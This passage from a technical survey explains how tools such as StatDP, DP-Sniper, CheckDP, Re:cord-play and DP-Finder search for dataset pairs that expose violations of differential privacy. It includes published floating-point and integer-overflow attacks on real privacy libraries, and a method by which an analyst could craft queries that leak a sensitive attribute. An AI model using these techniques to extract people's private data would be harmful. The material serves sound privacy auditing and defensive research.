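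StatDP gives each combination of a dataset pair and an output set a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the claim were true. Suppose a set has 500 hits in 1,000 runs on D′ and 68 on D, as in the earlier example, and the claimed ε is 1. StatDP keeps each of the 500 hits with probability e^(−1), or 37%, which leaves about 184. If a hit were exactly e times as likely on D′ as on D, this thinned count and the count on D would follow the same distribution. Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, shows that 184 and 68 are too far apart for that. Because the thinning is random, StatDP repeats it several times and averages the p-values. It also does the calculation with D and D′ swapped.

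StatDP selects the combination with the lowest p-value. It then runs the mechanism another 500,000 times on each of the two selected inputs and tests the chosen output set on the new results, rather than reporting the original p-value.

Reusing the old results would cause false alarms, through the selection bias described earlier. Suppose a correct mechanism leaks exactly as much as it is allowed to, and the tool tries 100 combinations. Each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such p-value would be 99.4%, so the tool would reject nearly every such mechanism. The tool tests only one combination on the fresh runs, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The tester can therefore search for as long as they like without adding false alarms, although a poor search will still miss violations.

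StatDP also ignores any set with fewer than 0.001 · n · e^ε hits in total, where n is the number of runs per dataset, to avoid choosing sets because of a few chance hits. With 100,000 runs and ε = 1.5, the threshold is 448 hits. An output that occurs in 0.3% of runs on D and never on D′ breaks the guarantee for every finite ε, but StatDP would not consider it on its own because it would get only about 300 hits.

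### The faults StatDP caught

Ding and colleagues tested seven faulty mechanisms, each with claimed ε of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and found counterexamples for all seven.

| Faulty mechanism | Pair in the counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy max that releases the value, Laplace noise | Five 1s; five 0s | At a claim of 0.2, refuted up to about 0.4 |
| Noisy max that releases the value, exponential noise | Five 1s; five 0s | At claims of 0.7 and 1.5, refuted at every ε tested, up to 2.2 |
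| Histogram with noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]; [2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Claims of 0.2 and 0.7 refuted |
| Sparse vector, never stops, no noise on the answers | Ten 1s; five 0s then five 2s | Refuted at every ε tested, up to 2.2 |
| Sparse vector, never stops | Five 1s then five 0s; five 0s then five 1s | Claims of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 refuted up to 0.5, 2.1 and 3.0 |
| Sparse vector, missing factor c in the noise | Five 1s then five 0s; five 0s then five 1s | Claims of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 refuted up to about 0.3, 1.1 and 2.3 |
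| Sparse vector that releases the noisy answer | Ten 1s; ten 0s | All three claims refuted, by small margins |

The histogram with a claimed ε of 1.5 correctly passed. Noise of scale 1.5 gives a true ε of 0.67, so the mistake makes this version more private than claimed.

The counterexample for the sparse vector version with no noise on the answers is simple enough to explain the bug. When all ten answers are 1, they fall on the same side of the noisy threshold, so the ten reports are identical. When the answers are five 0s followed by five 2s, a noisy threshold between 0 and 2 produces five "below" reports followed by five "above" ones, which the first dataset can never produce. If the pair were ten 1s and ten 2s instead, the ten reports would match one another on each dataset, and the pair ε would be only half the claimed ε, so the mechanism would pass.

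Tests on short inputs can detect some faults but underestimate their size. The sparse vector version that never stops has an infinite true ε, because every further answer leaks a little more. For a fixed noisy threshold, each report can add at most half the claimed ε to the privacy loss, so a pair of length 10 can show a loss of at most five times the claim, or 1.0 when the claim is 0.2. StatDP's result of 0.5 is well within this limit. The tool correctly rejected the claim, but the size of the violation it measured depends on the length of the input.

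The correct mechanisms are useful for checking the patterns because their true ε is known from a proof. StatDP could refute values of ε up to just below the claimed value for noisy max, the histogram and the correct sparse vector technique, so its list of patterns must contain a nearly worst-case pair for each of them. The patterns can't be checked this way for a mechanism without a proof.

The tests were quick, taking between 1.6 and 23 seconds for one value of ε on a machine with 32 logical cores. The fastest was for the sparse vector version without noise on the answers, and the slowest was for the version that releases the noisy answer. The slower mechanisms were mostly those with numerical outputs, which have many more output sets to try. Trying all seven patterns at both lengths would take 2.8 million runs of the mechanism to choose a winner and another million to test it. That many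 runs would be infeasible for a mechanism that trains a neural network, though easy for one that adds noise to ten numbers.

### DP-Sniper: a better output set for the same pairs

StatDP tries only the output sets that its authors thought of. DP-Sniper, which Benjamin Bichsel and three colleagues published in 2021, learns the set from the outputs. It trains a classifier to predict which of two inputs produced an output, then turns the classifier into an approximately optimal attack (Bichsel, 2022).

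To train the classifier, DP-Sniper runs the mechanism equally often on D and D′ and labels each output with its source. For a new output, the classifier estimates the probability p that it came from D. The ratio p/(1 − p) then estimates how many times as likely the output is on D as on D′. An output with p = 0.9 is about nine times as likely on D, which is a privacy loss of ln 9, or about 2.2. DP-Sniper ranks the outputs by p and puts the top-ranked ones in its output set S, stopping when S has a chosen probability c on D′. It then runs the mechanism again to get a lower bound on ε for that set.

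An outer loop called DD-Search, not the classifier, finds D and D′. It goes through a list of pairs generated by predetermined rules, calls DP-Sniper on each and keeps the pair with the strongest result. The group's released code, eth-sri's *DP-Sniper*, has the two parts in separate files and includes code from StatDP.

The better output sets still made a large difference. DP-Sniper reports lower bounds up to 12.4 times stronger than those of earlier tools, from a search that was 15.5 times faster. It also detected a floating-point bug in an implementation of the Laplace mechanism. The implementation claimed an ε of 0.1 but did not satisfy even 0.25, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the noise was not exactly Laplace. The input to this mechanism is a single number, so choosing a neighbouring pair is easy. It is harder to find the unusual set of outputs that reveals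 the bug, which a predefined list would be unlikely to include.

Askin and colleagues object that the method assumes the true probabilities have a form that its classifier can represent. Logistic regression, the simpler of its two classifiers, draws a straight boundary. For a mechanism that outputs one number, it can pick the outputs above or below a cut-off but not those in an interval around zero. The other classifier, a small neural network, can pick out such an interval. Askin and colleagues also calculate that DD-Search needs far more runs than their own method, which estimates the two output densities directly. For ten pairs, their method used between 500,000 and 3 million runs, or 0.05% to 0.32% of the roughly one billion that DD-Search would use.

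The choice of c also limits the ε that DP-Sniper can measure. If S has probability c on D′, its probability on D can be at most 1, so the measured ε cannot exceed ln(1/c). At c = 0.01, the limit is 4.6. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a study of methods for protecting people's identities in images, encountered this limit when comparing DP-Sniper with another test. On randomised response with an ε of 32, DP-Sniper's median lower bound was 0.54, 1.96 and 3.12 with total budgets of 60, 200 and 600 runs. In most other settings, the bound was negative or minus infinity, which means that the test found nothing. The comparison was hard for DP-Sniper because these budgets were small and split across four stages. It also used a fixed pair of inputs, so it did not test how well DD-Search finds pairs.

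Rare outputs take many runs to measure, which is a reason not to make c too small, but the limit can change which pair looks worst. In the survey from the previous section, the income pair has an infinite pair ε at δ = 0, because the mechanism publishes 1% of income answers unchanged. With c = 0.01, DP-Sniper must add blanks to the income pair's output set until the set has probability 0.01 on D′. The set then has probability 0.02 on D, so the measured ε is ln 2, or 0.69. The measured ε for the health pair is 1. DD-Search would therefore keep the health pair and discard the income pair, however many runs it had.

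StatDP and DP-Sniper were designed for pure differential privacy. *Group and Attack* (2023) criticises later tools for extending such methods to (ε, δ)-differential privacy by fixing either ε or δ during the search, which makes violations harder to find.

### Searching a grid

A tester who distrusts a hand-picked list can try every combination of a few allowed values. This is called a grid search. Suppose each query answer can take ten values, from 0 to 9, and can change by −1, 0 or +1 between D and D′. Each position then has 10 × 3 = 30 possibilities, and a list of n answers has 30ⁿ. At length 5, that is about 24 million pairs. At length 10, it is about 6 × 10¹⁴. (The count includes pairs with no change at all, and changes that take a 0 down to −1 or a 9 up to 10, but leaving these out makes little difference to the scale.)

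With 100,000 runs on each dataset, as in StatDP, the grid at length 5 needs about 5 × 10¹² runs. A computer doing a million runs per second would take 56 days. At length 10, it would take almost 4 million years.

Knowing something about the mechanism makes the grid smaller. Noisy max treats all positions alike, so pairs that differ only in the order of their positions are equivalent. Testing only one of each equivalent set reduces the 24 million pairs at length 5 to 278,256, and the grid at length 10 to 636 million. This reduction doesn't apply to the sparse vector technique, which processes queries in order and may stop early. Neighbouring histograms differ in only one count, which leaves a million pairs at length 5 and 200 billion at length 10.

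Grids are practical when the input has very few numbers. Askin and colleagues tested the Laplace mechanism by comparing an exact answer of 0 with answers of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For a version of noisy max that releases the largest of three noisy values, they fixed one dataset at (½, ½, ½) and compared it with the 27 points whose coordinates are 0, ½ or 1. The largest privacy loss was at the corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). This loss was about half the true ε, which is reached only when one dataset is at (0, 0, 0) and the other is at (1, 1, 1).

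In that example, a tester who tried only the corners of the grid would have found the same maximum. The StatDP patterns rely on the same idea, changing each answer either by the full amount allowed or not at all. *DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) used numerical optimisation instead of a fixed list to look for bad pairs.

### When short, simple inputs are enough

Lists of patterns rest on the assumption that any fault in a mechanism will show on some input that is short, simple and extreme. This is a reasonable starting point because most privacy bugs come from too little noise or from releasing something that should have stayed hidden, and neither depends on the details of the data. A large change in the exact answers usually makes such bugs easier to see. Small datasets can also be more revealing than large ones, as with the faulty average described earlier, whose violation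 was obvious with one record but invisible with a hundred.

Ding and colleagues chose simple inputs so that each run would be fast and a developer could trace a counterexample through the code by hand. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) starts its list of test datasets with an empty one. It notes that black-box tests need millions of runs and recommends keeping the privacy code separate from the slow code that fetches data. It also warns that testing two stages of a system together is less likely to expose a bug that is only in the first stage.

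A readable counterexample helps less when the code is long. For a ten-line mechanism, the pair "ten 1s against five 0s and five 2s" points almost directly to the missing noise. In a long pipeline with many mechanisms, even a simple input leaves a lot of code to search. Desfontaines argues in a blog post on finding privacy bugs that a black-box test of such a pipeline reveals only that "something is wrong somewhere".

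The assumption fails for a mechanism whose fault appears on only one particular input. Ding and colleagues give an example that always outputs 0, except when the input is [1], in which case it outputs 1 with probability e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,100. It does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. They say that showing this would take billions of runs, but that is true only for refuting values of ε above about 10. With 500,000 runs on each input, a tester would expect 62 outputs of 1 from [1] and none from [0], which is enough for an empirical ε of about 2.6 at 95% confidence. StatDP would still miss the fault because it requires a minimum number of hits.

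A less obvious trigger is much harder to find. Askin and colleagues describe the same mechanism with an arbitrary target dataset in place of [1]. If the target is [7, 3, 3, 9, 1] and the mechanism always releases it without noise, any pair containing the target would expose the fault in a few runs. But none of the seven patterns contains it, and a tester who picked pairs at random from the grid of 24 million would pick one containing the target about once in 50,000 tries. For datasets of length 10, the chance would be about one in 5 billion. Askin and colleagues conclude that a tester may need the source code to detect such cases reliably.

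This can also happen without a planted trigger. A program might store each count in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, so that a count of 256 wraps round to 0. One extra person can then change the stored value by 255 instead of 1, and with Laplace noise of scale 1, the ε for that pair is 255 instead of 1. The StatDP patterns never go above 2 and the grid never goes above 10, so neither would detect the problem. A programmer who knew how the program stored its counts would try 255 and 256 first.

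## Deriving the pair from knowledge of the mechanism

A tester who knows how a mechanism adds its noise can often skip the search for a pair. For the standard mechanisms, a few lines of algebra show which change to one record has the largest effect and which outputs reveal it.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

Suppose a query's exact answer is 0 on D and s on D′, and the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale b. The likelihood of an output x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b) on D and to e^(−|x − s|/b) on D′, so the logarithm of the ratio, with D′ on top, is

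(|x| − |x − s|)/b.

This never exceeds s/b, and it equals s/b for every output of s or more. The tester should therefore choose records that change the answer by the full sensitivity, then count the outputs of s or more. The earlier test of a patient count did this with s = 1. The same pair is the worst when δ is positive, because integrating the densities for ε between 0 and s/b gives a divergence of 1 − e^((ε − s/b)/2), which grows with s.

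With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the privacy loss is s(x − s/2)/σ², which is linear in x. It exceeds ε when x is above s/2 + εσ²/s, so the best output set is everything above that cut-off. If s, σ and ε are all 1, the cut-off is 1.5. The output exceeds it with probability 0.309 on D′ and 0.067 on D, so the divergence is 0.309 − e × 0.067 = 0.127, which agrees with the general formula given earlier.

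The algebra also shows which part of a long output to test. In a step of DP-SGD, the noisy sum of gradients may have millions of components, but its mean differs between D and D′ only along the gradient of the changed record. A tester who knows that gradient can project the output onto it. González and colleagues do this and, after rescaling, compare samples from two normal distributions with means 0 and 1. On a non-private implementation, their test ruled out an ε of 0.01 per step after 60 observations on average.

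### Gaussian noise with subsampling

With Poisson subsampling, the pair described earlier has an extra record of value 1 in D′ and zeros everywhere else, so the output is normal on D and a mixture of two normal distributions on D′. If each record enters the batch with probability γ, dividing the mixture by the density on D gives a privacy loss of

ln(1 − γ + γ · e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²))).

The loss still rises with x, so the best output set is again everything above a cut-off. The cut-off is now 1/2 + σ² · ln((e^ε − 1 + γ)/γ). With γ = 0.1 and σ = ε = 1, it increases from 1.5 to 3.4, and the divergence falls from 0.127 to 0.0002. A tester who kept the old cut-off of 1.5 would find no violation of ε = 1 even with unlimited runs, because outputs above 1.5 are only about 1.4 times as likely on D′ as on D.

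No other pair is worse. Suppose the other records are not zero, and an attacker learns which of them entered the batch. The attacker can subtract their total from the output, which leaves the same comparison between a normal distribution and a mixture. Without that knowledge, the attacker can do no better. Non-zero shared records therefore cannot increase the divergence, and a shorter gradient for the extra record reduces it. When the divergence is measured in the opposite direction, with the normal distribution first, the same pair is still the worst, but low outputs are the revealing ones. This argument relies on Poisson subsampling and the add/remove rule; fixed-size batches have a different worst case.

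### From one step to thousands

DP-SGD repeats the noisy step many times, and the formulas above cover only one step. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) computes the privacy of the whole sequence from a dominating pair of distributions for each step. The privacy losses from separate steps add up, so the method must calculate the distribution of a sum of thousands of random losses, which is fast only if each loss takes one of a limited number of values.

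Their method chooses those values so that the result never understates δ. It calculates the divergence exactly at a few values of e^ε and joins the points with straight lines. The true curve is convex, so the lines lie on or above it. For the Gaussian mechanism with σ and the sensitivity both 1, the divergence is 0.383 at e^ε = 1 and 0.110 at e^ε = 3. The line between them gives 0.246 at e^ε = 2, where the exact value is 0.191. A finer grid reduces the gap, and Doroshenko and colleagues prove that no other upper bound restricted to the same grid is closer to the true curve. An older method rounds every loss up to the next grid value, and its bound is never better and usually worse.

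They also use tangents to construct a curve below the true one. This curve gives a lower bound on the mechanism's δ only if a real pair of neighbouring datasets is known to produce the dominating distributions over the whole sequence.

González and colleagues list *Connect the Dots* among ways of identifying worst-case datasets, describing it as "explicit construction under strong parametric assumptions". That phrase fits the derivations above well, as they all assume a known formula for the noise. It fits *Connect the Dots* less well, because Doroshenko and colleagues take the dominating pair as given and do not construct any datasets. González and colleagues probably list the paper there because they use "worst-case" and "dominating" interchangeably for pairs of neighbouring datasets in that passage.

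### The design and the code

A derived pair is the worst one for the mechanism as designed, while a test is supposed to catch mistakes in the code. The derived pair still shows the largest possible loss if a programmer halves the noise by mistake, but other bugs change which pair is worst.

Suppose a mechanism should clip every value to between −1 and 1 before adding them up, but the code adds the original values. The derivation gives a pair of datasets that differ by one record with value 1. The code handles that record correctly, so the test passes however many times the tester runs it. A record of 50 would produce a privacy loss of 50 times the claimed ε, but the derivation excludes it because clipping should have reduced it to 1. Cebere and colleagues found this fault in the covariance function of SmartNoise SDK, a library for private statistics. The function creates a clipped copy of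 the data, sets the noise for that copy, and then computes the covariance from the original.

To derive a pair that covers such mistakes, the tester has to look at the code itself.

### CheckDP: a proof or a counterexample from the source code

*CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) analyses a mechanism without running it. It takes the source code, the claimed ε and a limit on how much each query answer may change between neighbours. It returns either a proof that the claim holds for every neighbouring pair, or a specific pair and output that violate it.

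The proofs use randomness alignment. If a query's answer rises from 3 to 4, lowering the noise by 1 keeps the output the same. With Laplace noise of scale b, shifting the noise by 1 changes its likelihood by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so the shift adds at most 1/b to the privacy loss. An alignment is a rule for how far to shift each noise value when the input changes. It proves the claim if it always reproduces the output, never maps two noise values to the same value, and keeps the total privacy loss to at most ε.

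The sparse vector technique is an example. Suppose each answer changes by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, and the noise has scale 2/ε on the threshold and 4c/ε on each answer, where c is the number of "above" reports allowed. CheckDP found an alignment that raises the threshold noise by 1, which adds ε/2 to the privacy loss. Every "below" report then stays the same without adding to the loss, because no answer can rise by more than the threshold did. For each "above" report, the alignment shifts the answer's noise by 1 minus the change in the answer, so the shift is at most 2. Over c such reports, this adds at most c × 2 × ε/(4c) = ε/2, which brings the total to at most ε. The total reaches ε only if the answers reported as "above" fall by 1, which suggests testing a pair where those answers fall and the others rise.

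CheckDP finds the alignment by trial and correction. It starts from a template with unknown coefficients and a first guess that moves no noise. One program looks for an input on which the current guess fails, and another looks for coefficients that work on all the failing inputs found so far. If the first program finds no more failures, CheckDP passes the alignment to a separate verifier. If the second finds no suitable coefficients, CheckDP looks for a single input on which no alignment works, then checks it with a solver that calculates the output probabilities exactly.

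For the faulty sparse vector version that releases the noisy answer, this search produced query answers of five 0s for one dataset and four 1s followed by a −1 for the other, with a threshold of 0. The output that reveals the fault is four "below" reports followed by the number 1. The released number shows that the noisy threshold was at most 1, so an alignment can no longer raise the threshold freely.

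Wang and colleagues tried the tool on nine faulty mechanisms and found a counterexample for each in 2 to 14 seconds. It also proved all the correct mechanisms in their tests, in at most 70 seconds each. The sampling tools StatDP and DP-Finder had trouble with three of the faulty ones:

- A version of the sparse vector technique releases too much only when an answer is far above the threshold, which rarely happens. Both sampling tools missed it.
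- A running-sum mechanism releases a sum without noise in a branch of the code that seldom runs. DP-Finder missed it, and StatDP found it only after the researchers set some arguments by hand.
- A sparse vector version has an ε of 1.1 but claims 1. Both tools missed it. The difficulty here lies mainly in measuring so small an excess, whichever pair the tool picks.

Four of the nine pairs printed as counterexamples change the last answer by 2 or 3, although the rule allows a change of only 1. The second column may list the changes instead of the new answers, since all nine pairs are valid if read that way.

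A proof from CheckDP removes the need to choose a pair, but only for a narrow class of programs. The tool handles pure differential privacy and Laplace noise, and users have to write the mechanism in its own small language. Some private mechanisms may have no alignment of the form it searches for, and it would return no answer for those, although this did not happen in the tests. It also assumes that the stated sensitivity is correct and that computers do arithmetic with exact real numbers.

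### Sums that change more than they should

*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) found that neither assumption held in the libraries it examined. It looked at the most basic operation, adding up values between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. In exact arithmetic, replacing one value changes the sum by at most U − L, but a computer rounds its results, which can make the change far larger.

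An imaginary calculator that keeps three significant digits and rounds halves up illustrates the effect. Let L = 1.04 and U = 1.05, and take eleven values, the first ten equal to 1.04. Their running total reaches 10.4 without rounding. The exact sum is then 11.44 if the last value is 1.04 and 11.45 if it is 1.05, which the calculator rounds to 11.4 and 11.5. Changing the last value by 0.01 therefore changes the displayed sum by 0.1, so noise that should give ε = 1 gives ε = 10.

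The same thing happens with the 64-bit numbers that most software uses. In one example with 17 values, the first 16 equal L = 1 + 2⁻⁴⁹ and the last changes from L to U = L + 2⁻⁵². The exact sums differ by 2⁻⁵², but the computed sums differ by 2⁻⁴⁸, 16 times as much. A tester who followed the Laplace derivation and chose the largest and smallest allowed values would have the right last record, but the violation also depends on the 16 shared records, which have no effect in the derivation.

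This example needs the substitution rule and bounds that are very close together. For the add/remove rule, Casacuberta and colleagues use a pair in which rounding errors build up. The extra record pushes the running total up to a power of two, where the gap between representable numbers doubles. The remaining records alternate between a small positive value and a small negative one. Without the extra record, each positive value cancels with the negative value after it. With it, the computer rounds the positive value up to a full gap and the negative value to zero, so the total keeps growing. With n values, the sensitivity for 64-bit numbers is 1 + n²/2⁵⁵ times the assumed sensitivity, or 33 times at about a billion values. For 32-bit numbers the divisor is 2²⁶, and about 33,000 values are enough for a factor of 17.

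The order of the records can matter even more. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. If a list has 16,777,216 ones followed by 8,388,608 twos, the computed sum is 33,554,432, which is correct. If the twos come first, the total reaches 16,777,216 and stays there, because adding each 1 has no effect. The two lists contain the same records, but their computed sums differ by almost 17 million. Whether they count as neighbours depends on whether the rule treats a dataset as ordered, which most libraries did not make clear. Casacuberta and colleagues propose stating this explicitly, or shuffling the records at random before adding them.

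Integer sums can overflow, like the one-byte count described earlier. With 64-bit unsigned integers and values up to 2⁴⁷, the sum of 131,073 values can wrap round to 0 when one value changes from 0 to 1.

The overflow attack succeeded on IBM's diffprivlib, and the 17-value type of attack succeeded on diffprivlib, Chorus, OpenDP and Google's library. In one experiment with a claimed ε of 0.5, Casacuberta and colleagues guessed the dataset incorrectly in only 3 of 20,000 runs. If the claim had been true, even the best attacker would have guessed incorrectly in about 7,500 runs on average. The maintainers all indicated that they were working on fixes.

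An analyst who can write queries may be able to create these lists, though nobody's data would look like them by chance. The query can use each person's ID to replace their record with a chosen number, and make the target's number depend on a sensitive yes/no attribute. The library then adds up one of the two lists, and the analyst learns the attribute from the noisy sum.

### Comparing two runs of a pipeline

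Casacuberta and colleagues found these faults while writing proofs for OpenDP by hand. Cebere and colleagues automate part of that inspection with Re:cord-play, a tool for ordinary Python code. A typical pipeline calculates a query, passes the result to a noise function, processes the noisy output and may repeat the cycle. The tool assumes at first that the noise functions are correct and checks the code around them.

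The tool runs the pipeline once on D and records the input, settings and output of every noise function, along with the state of the random number generator. It then runs the pipeline on D′, but makes each noise function return the output recorded on D. Everything after the noise functions should be identical in the two runs, because it should depend only on the noisy outputs. If the program takes a different branch or uses a different noise scale, private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The tool also measures how much the input to each noise function changed between the runs and compares that with the declared sensitivity.

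*Research post*, an article by Erb and Fitzsimons on Damien Desfontaines's blog, gives the example of a pipeline that multiplies a count by 2 but declares a sensitivity of 1. The input to the Laplace function is 6 on three records and 8 on four. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so the tool reports a fault and points to that call. The tool needs only two runs and no statistics.

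If a noise function is untrusted, a second version of the tool runs it many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss. The tool then combines the estimates for all the functions using the accounting method of Doroshenko and colleagues. Sampling one function takes much less computation than sampling the whole pipeline, since the function's output is often a single number.

Erb and Fitzsimons slightly overstate their result by describing the 13 violations in 12 libraries as previously unknown. The paper's summary shows faults in eight of the libraries, and a user had reported the one in Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, more than two years earlier. The paper also describes a fault in SmartNoise SQL that makes the reported ε too high, which wastes accuracy but does not leak data. Even so, the audits took only a few days, and the faults were in code that specialists maintain.

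The tool still depends heavily on the pair. Besides the SmartNoise covariance fault, which needs a record far outside the bounds, the findings include these:

| Library and function | Fault | Data needed to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Uses a feature's lower bound where it needs the larger of the two bounds | A feature with bounds such as 0 and 10, and a record near 10 |
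| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Reads the list of classes from the data | A class with only one member, whom D′ leaves out |
| dpmm, AIM and PrivBayes | Infer the range of each column from the data | An added record with a new highest value |
| Private-PGM, JAM | Declares too low a sensitivity for a score that can change by 4 | A replacement that moves two error terms in opposite directions |
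| Opacus, DP-SGD | Uses the exact size of the dataset as a setting | An added or removed record; a substitution shows nothing |

The first fault can also be detected only with some settings. With bounds of −5 and 5, the lower bound gives the correct sensitivity, so no pair of datasets would reveal the fault.

Cebere and colleagues generate small random datasets, for example 200 records with two columns, and change one record by simple rules. They copy an existing record, draw a new one at random, or insert values extremely large or outside the range of the rest. They also try infinite and undefined values, which most of the libraries handle badly. These rules are well suited to finding the faults in the table, but they would almost never produce the 17 values in the rounding example. If a tester supplied that pair, the tool should detect the fault, because it compares the sums as the computer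 calculated them.

Re:cord-play needs far fewer runs per pair than sampling does. StatDP uses 200,000 runs to score one pair, and Re:cord-play could check 100,000 pairs with that many. Checking more pairs does not help with a fault on a path that the program takes only once in 10,000 runs, unless one of the recorded runs happens to take it. A developer also has to mark the noise functions and the values that should stay constant, and may overlook one. Cebere and colleagues treat the choice of datasets as a separate problem and suggest combining their tool with methods that search for revealing pairs.

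## Searching by numerical optimisation

A search program measures the privacy loss on one pair of neighbouring datasets, uses the result to choose another pair, and continues until the loss stops rising or time runs out. It relies less on someone having already thought of the right pattern, as a fixed list does, or on the code matching its design, as a derivation does.

### The function to maximise

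For a pair D and D′ and an output set S, the program tries to maximise

L(D, D′, S) = ln(P[M(D) ∈ S] / P[M(D′) ∈ S]).

At δ = 0, the true ε is the supremum of L over all neighbouring pairs and all output sets. For a positive δ, the program subtracts δ from the probability on D before dividing.

Bichsel and colleagues first tried to optimise without sampling, using one program to calculate the probabilities exactly and another to maximise the result. Even for inputs of two numbers, the maximisation had not finished after six hours. In practice, a search has to work with estimates from a limited number of runs, and random error in those estimates can hide which changes to the inputs increase the result.

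Suppose the earlier mechanism, with half the required noise, releases a sum of values between 0 and 1 instead of a patient count. If the two sums differ by 1, the privacy loss is 2. If they differ by 0.99, the loss for the same output set is 1.98. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to show reliably which pair has the greater loss. Reducing the standard error of the difference between the estimates to 0.01, half the true difference, would take about 300,000 runs on each dataset.

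The function can also be flat. Adding the same number to every count in noisy max does not change the loss. In the earlier example of a mechanism that fails only on the dataset [7, 3, 3, 9, 1], the loss is 0 on every pair that lacks this dataset, so a program that starts from one of those pairs has no slope to follow.

The highest loss estimate in a search is usually too high. Suppose a program tries 50 pairs that all have a true loss of 2, with a standard error of 0.12 for each estimate. The highest estimate will average about 2.27, because the program picks the pair with the largest overestimate. Rare outputs make this worse. An output with a probability of 0.1% on both datasets can easily turn up three times in 1,000 runs on D and once on D′, which gives an apparent loss of 1.1 when the true loss is 0. *Curator Attack* (2024) notes that sampling gives large errors for small probabilities,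 and that DP-Sniper and Askin and colleagues' tool therefore ignore them. A tester can remove the bias by retesting the winning pair on fresh samples, as StatDP does, but the search may still have chosen a pair with an inflated estimate over one with a higher true loss.

### How DP-Finder works

Bichsel and colleagues' tool, DP-Finder, deals with the random error and the flatness by working inside the mechanism's code. It starts from a random neighbouring pair and a random output set. It then draws all the noise the mechanism needs for a few thousand runs and keeps those draws fixed, using the same ones for D and D′.

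Sharing the noise makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the exact answer is 0 on D and 1 on D′, and S contains all outputs of 1 or more. A noise draw of 1 or more gives a hit on both datasets, and a draw below 0 gives a hit on neither. Draws in between give a hit on D′ alone, so only they affect the difference between the two counts. In one of Bichsel and colleagues' examples, S has a probability of 3.24% on one dataset and 3.04% on the other, and the hits have a correlation of 0.97. Sharing the noise then reduces the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of about 30. They saw correlations as high as 0.999, which would reduce the number of runs by a factor of about 1,000.

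DP-Finder begins with 2,000 draws and doubles the number until the estimated loss is accurate to about 0.002. This scheme assumes that the noise distribution does not depend on the data. It therefore cannot handle the faulty average described earlier, whose noise scale reveals the number of records, unless the tool stops sharing draws or reweights them.

With the noise fixed, each run is an ordinary program that returns 1 if the output falls in S and 0 otherwise. A tiny change to the data usually leaves every run's result the same, so the estimate is a staircase with no slope to follow. DP-Finder replaces each yes/no condition with a smooth function. For example, it turns the condition a ≤ b into

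1 / (1 + e^(−50(b − a))).

The number that replaces the test of whether b exceeds a is 0.73 when b is larger by 0.02 and 0.99995 when b is larger by 0.2. "A and B" becomes the product of the two values, and an if-else statement becomes a weighted average of its branches. The total now rises or falls slightly with every change to the data.

The constant 50 is a compromise, because a larger value follows the original program more closely but leaves fewer draws contributing to the slope. If the threshold and an answer both have Laplace noise of scale 20 and are equal before noise, only about 5 of 2,000 draws bring them within 0.1 of each other.

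A standard optimiser then adjusts D and D′ to increase the estimated loss. The datasets must remain neighbours, and the output set must keep an estimated probability of at least 1%, which excludes the rarest outputs, whose estimates are least reliable. DP-Finder repeats the process from 50 random starts and keeps the pair with the highest estimated loss.

The different starts matter because some output sets limit the loss that any pair can reach. In one example, the mechanism reports whether each of two answers is above a threshold, with noise of scale 20 on the threshold and on each answer. The search started from the pair [7.4, 4.7] and [8.1, 4.6], with the output "below, below". The optimiser moved the pair to [49.4, 49.4] and [50.4, 50.4], where both answers change by the full amount allowed, and the loss rose to 0.05. No pair can give a higher loss with this output, because raising the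 threshold noise by 1 offsets any allowed increase in the answers, which limits the loss to 1/20. With the output "above, below", the loss can approach 0.1.

The optimiser can also overfit the datasets to the particular noise draws, for instance by moving an answer until a chance cluster of draws counts for D but not for D′. DP-Finder therefore passes the final pair to a solver that calculates the probabilities exactly. This calculation is much easier than the one that failed at the outset, because the datasets are now specific numbers. The solver finished in every experiment; if it had not, DP-Finder would have used a larger sample instead.

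The exact check also guards against false reports of infinite privacy loss. If some draws give a hit on D but none do on D′, DP-Finder skips the optimisation and reports the starting pair as a violation at every ε. A finite sample cannot establish this, because the output may be rare on D′ rather than impossible.

The method needs source code and handles only arithmetic, simple conditions and loops of known length. Bichsel and colleagues' prototype did not automate the smoothing, so the user had to supply the smoothed program.

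### What DP-Finder found

Bichsel and colleagues tested nine mechanisms, including six versions of the sparse vector technique. For each mechanism, they compared the exact losses of the 50 optimised pairs with those of 50 random pairs. The median loss was 2 to 33 times higher for the optimised pairs. For a version of noisy max with exponential noise, all 50 searches came very close to the proven limit.

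These figures probably overstate the advantage of optimisation. A tester keeps the best of the 50 pairs, not the median, so a random search needs only one good pair. The two methods also had the same number of pairs but not the same computing time. Each optimised pair took up to five minutes on average on a 128-core machine. In five minutes, a tester who can run the mechanism a million times per second could score 1,500 random pairs, with 100,000 runs per dataset.

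The factor of 33 comes from a noisy sum, where the random triples used a particularly poor output set: an interval centred on the exact sum for D. Adding a record shifts the output distribution, so the interval loses probability on one side but gains nearly as much on the other. With Laplace noise of scale 10, for example, adding a record of 0.5 gives a privacy loss of about 0.004 for this interval, while a one-sided set would give 0.05. Much of the gain probably came from moving the data away from the centre of the interval, which a better output set would have made unnecessary.

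The results are easiest to interpret when the search comes close to a proven limit. For noisy max with a proven ε of 0.1, DP-Finder found a loss of 0.099, so the search worked and the proof is essentially tight. For above-threshold, a version of the sparse vector technique, run on four answers, it found a loss of 0.173 against a proven limit of 0.45. The search may have missed larger losses, the proven limit may be loose, or both, and Bichsel and colleagues leave the question open.

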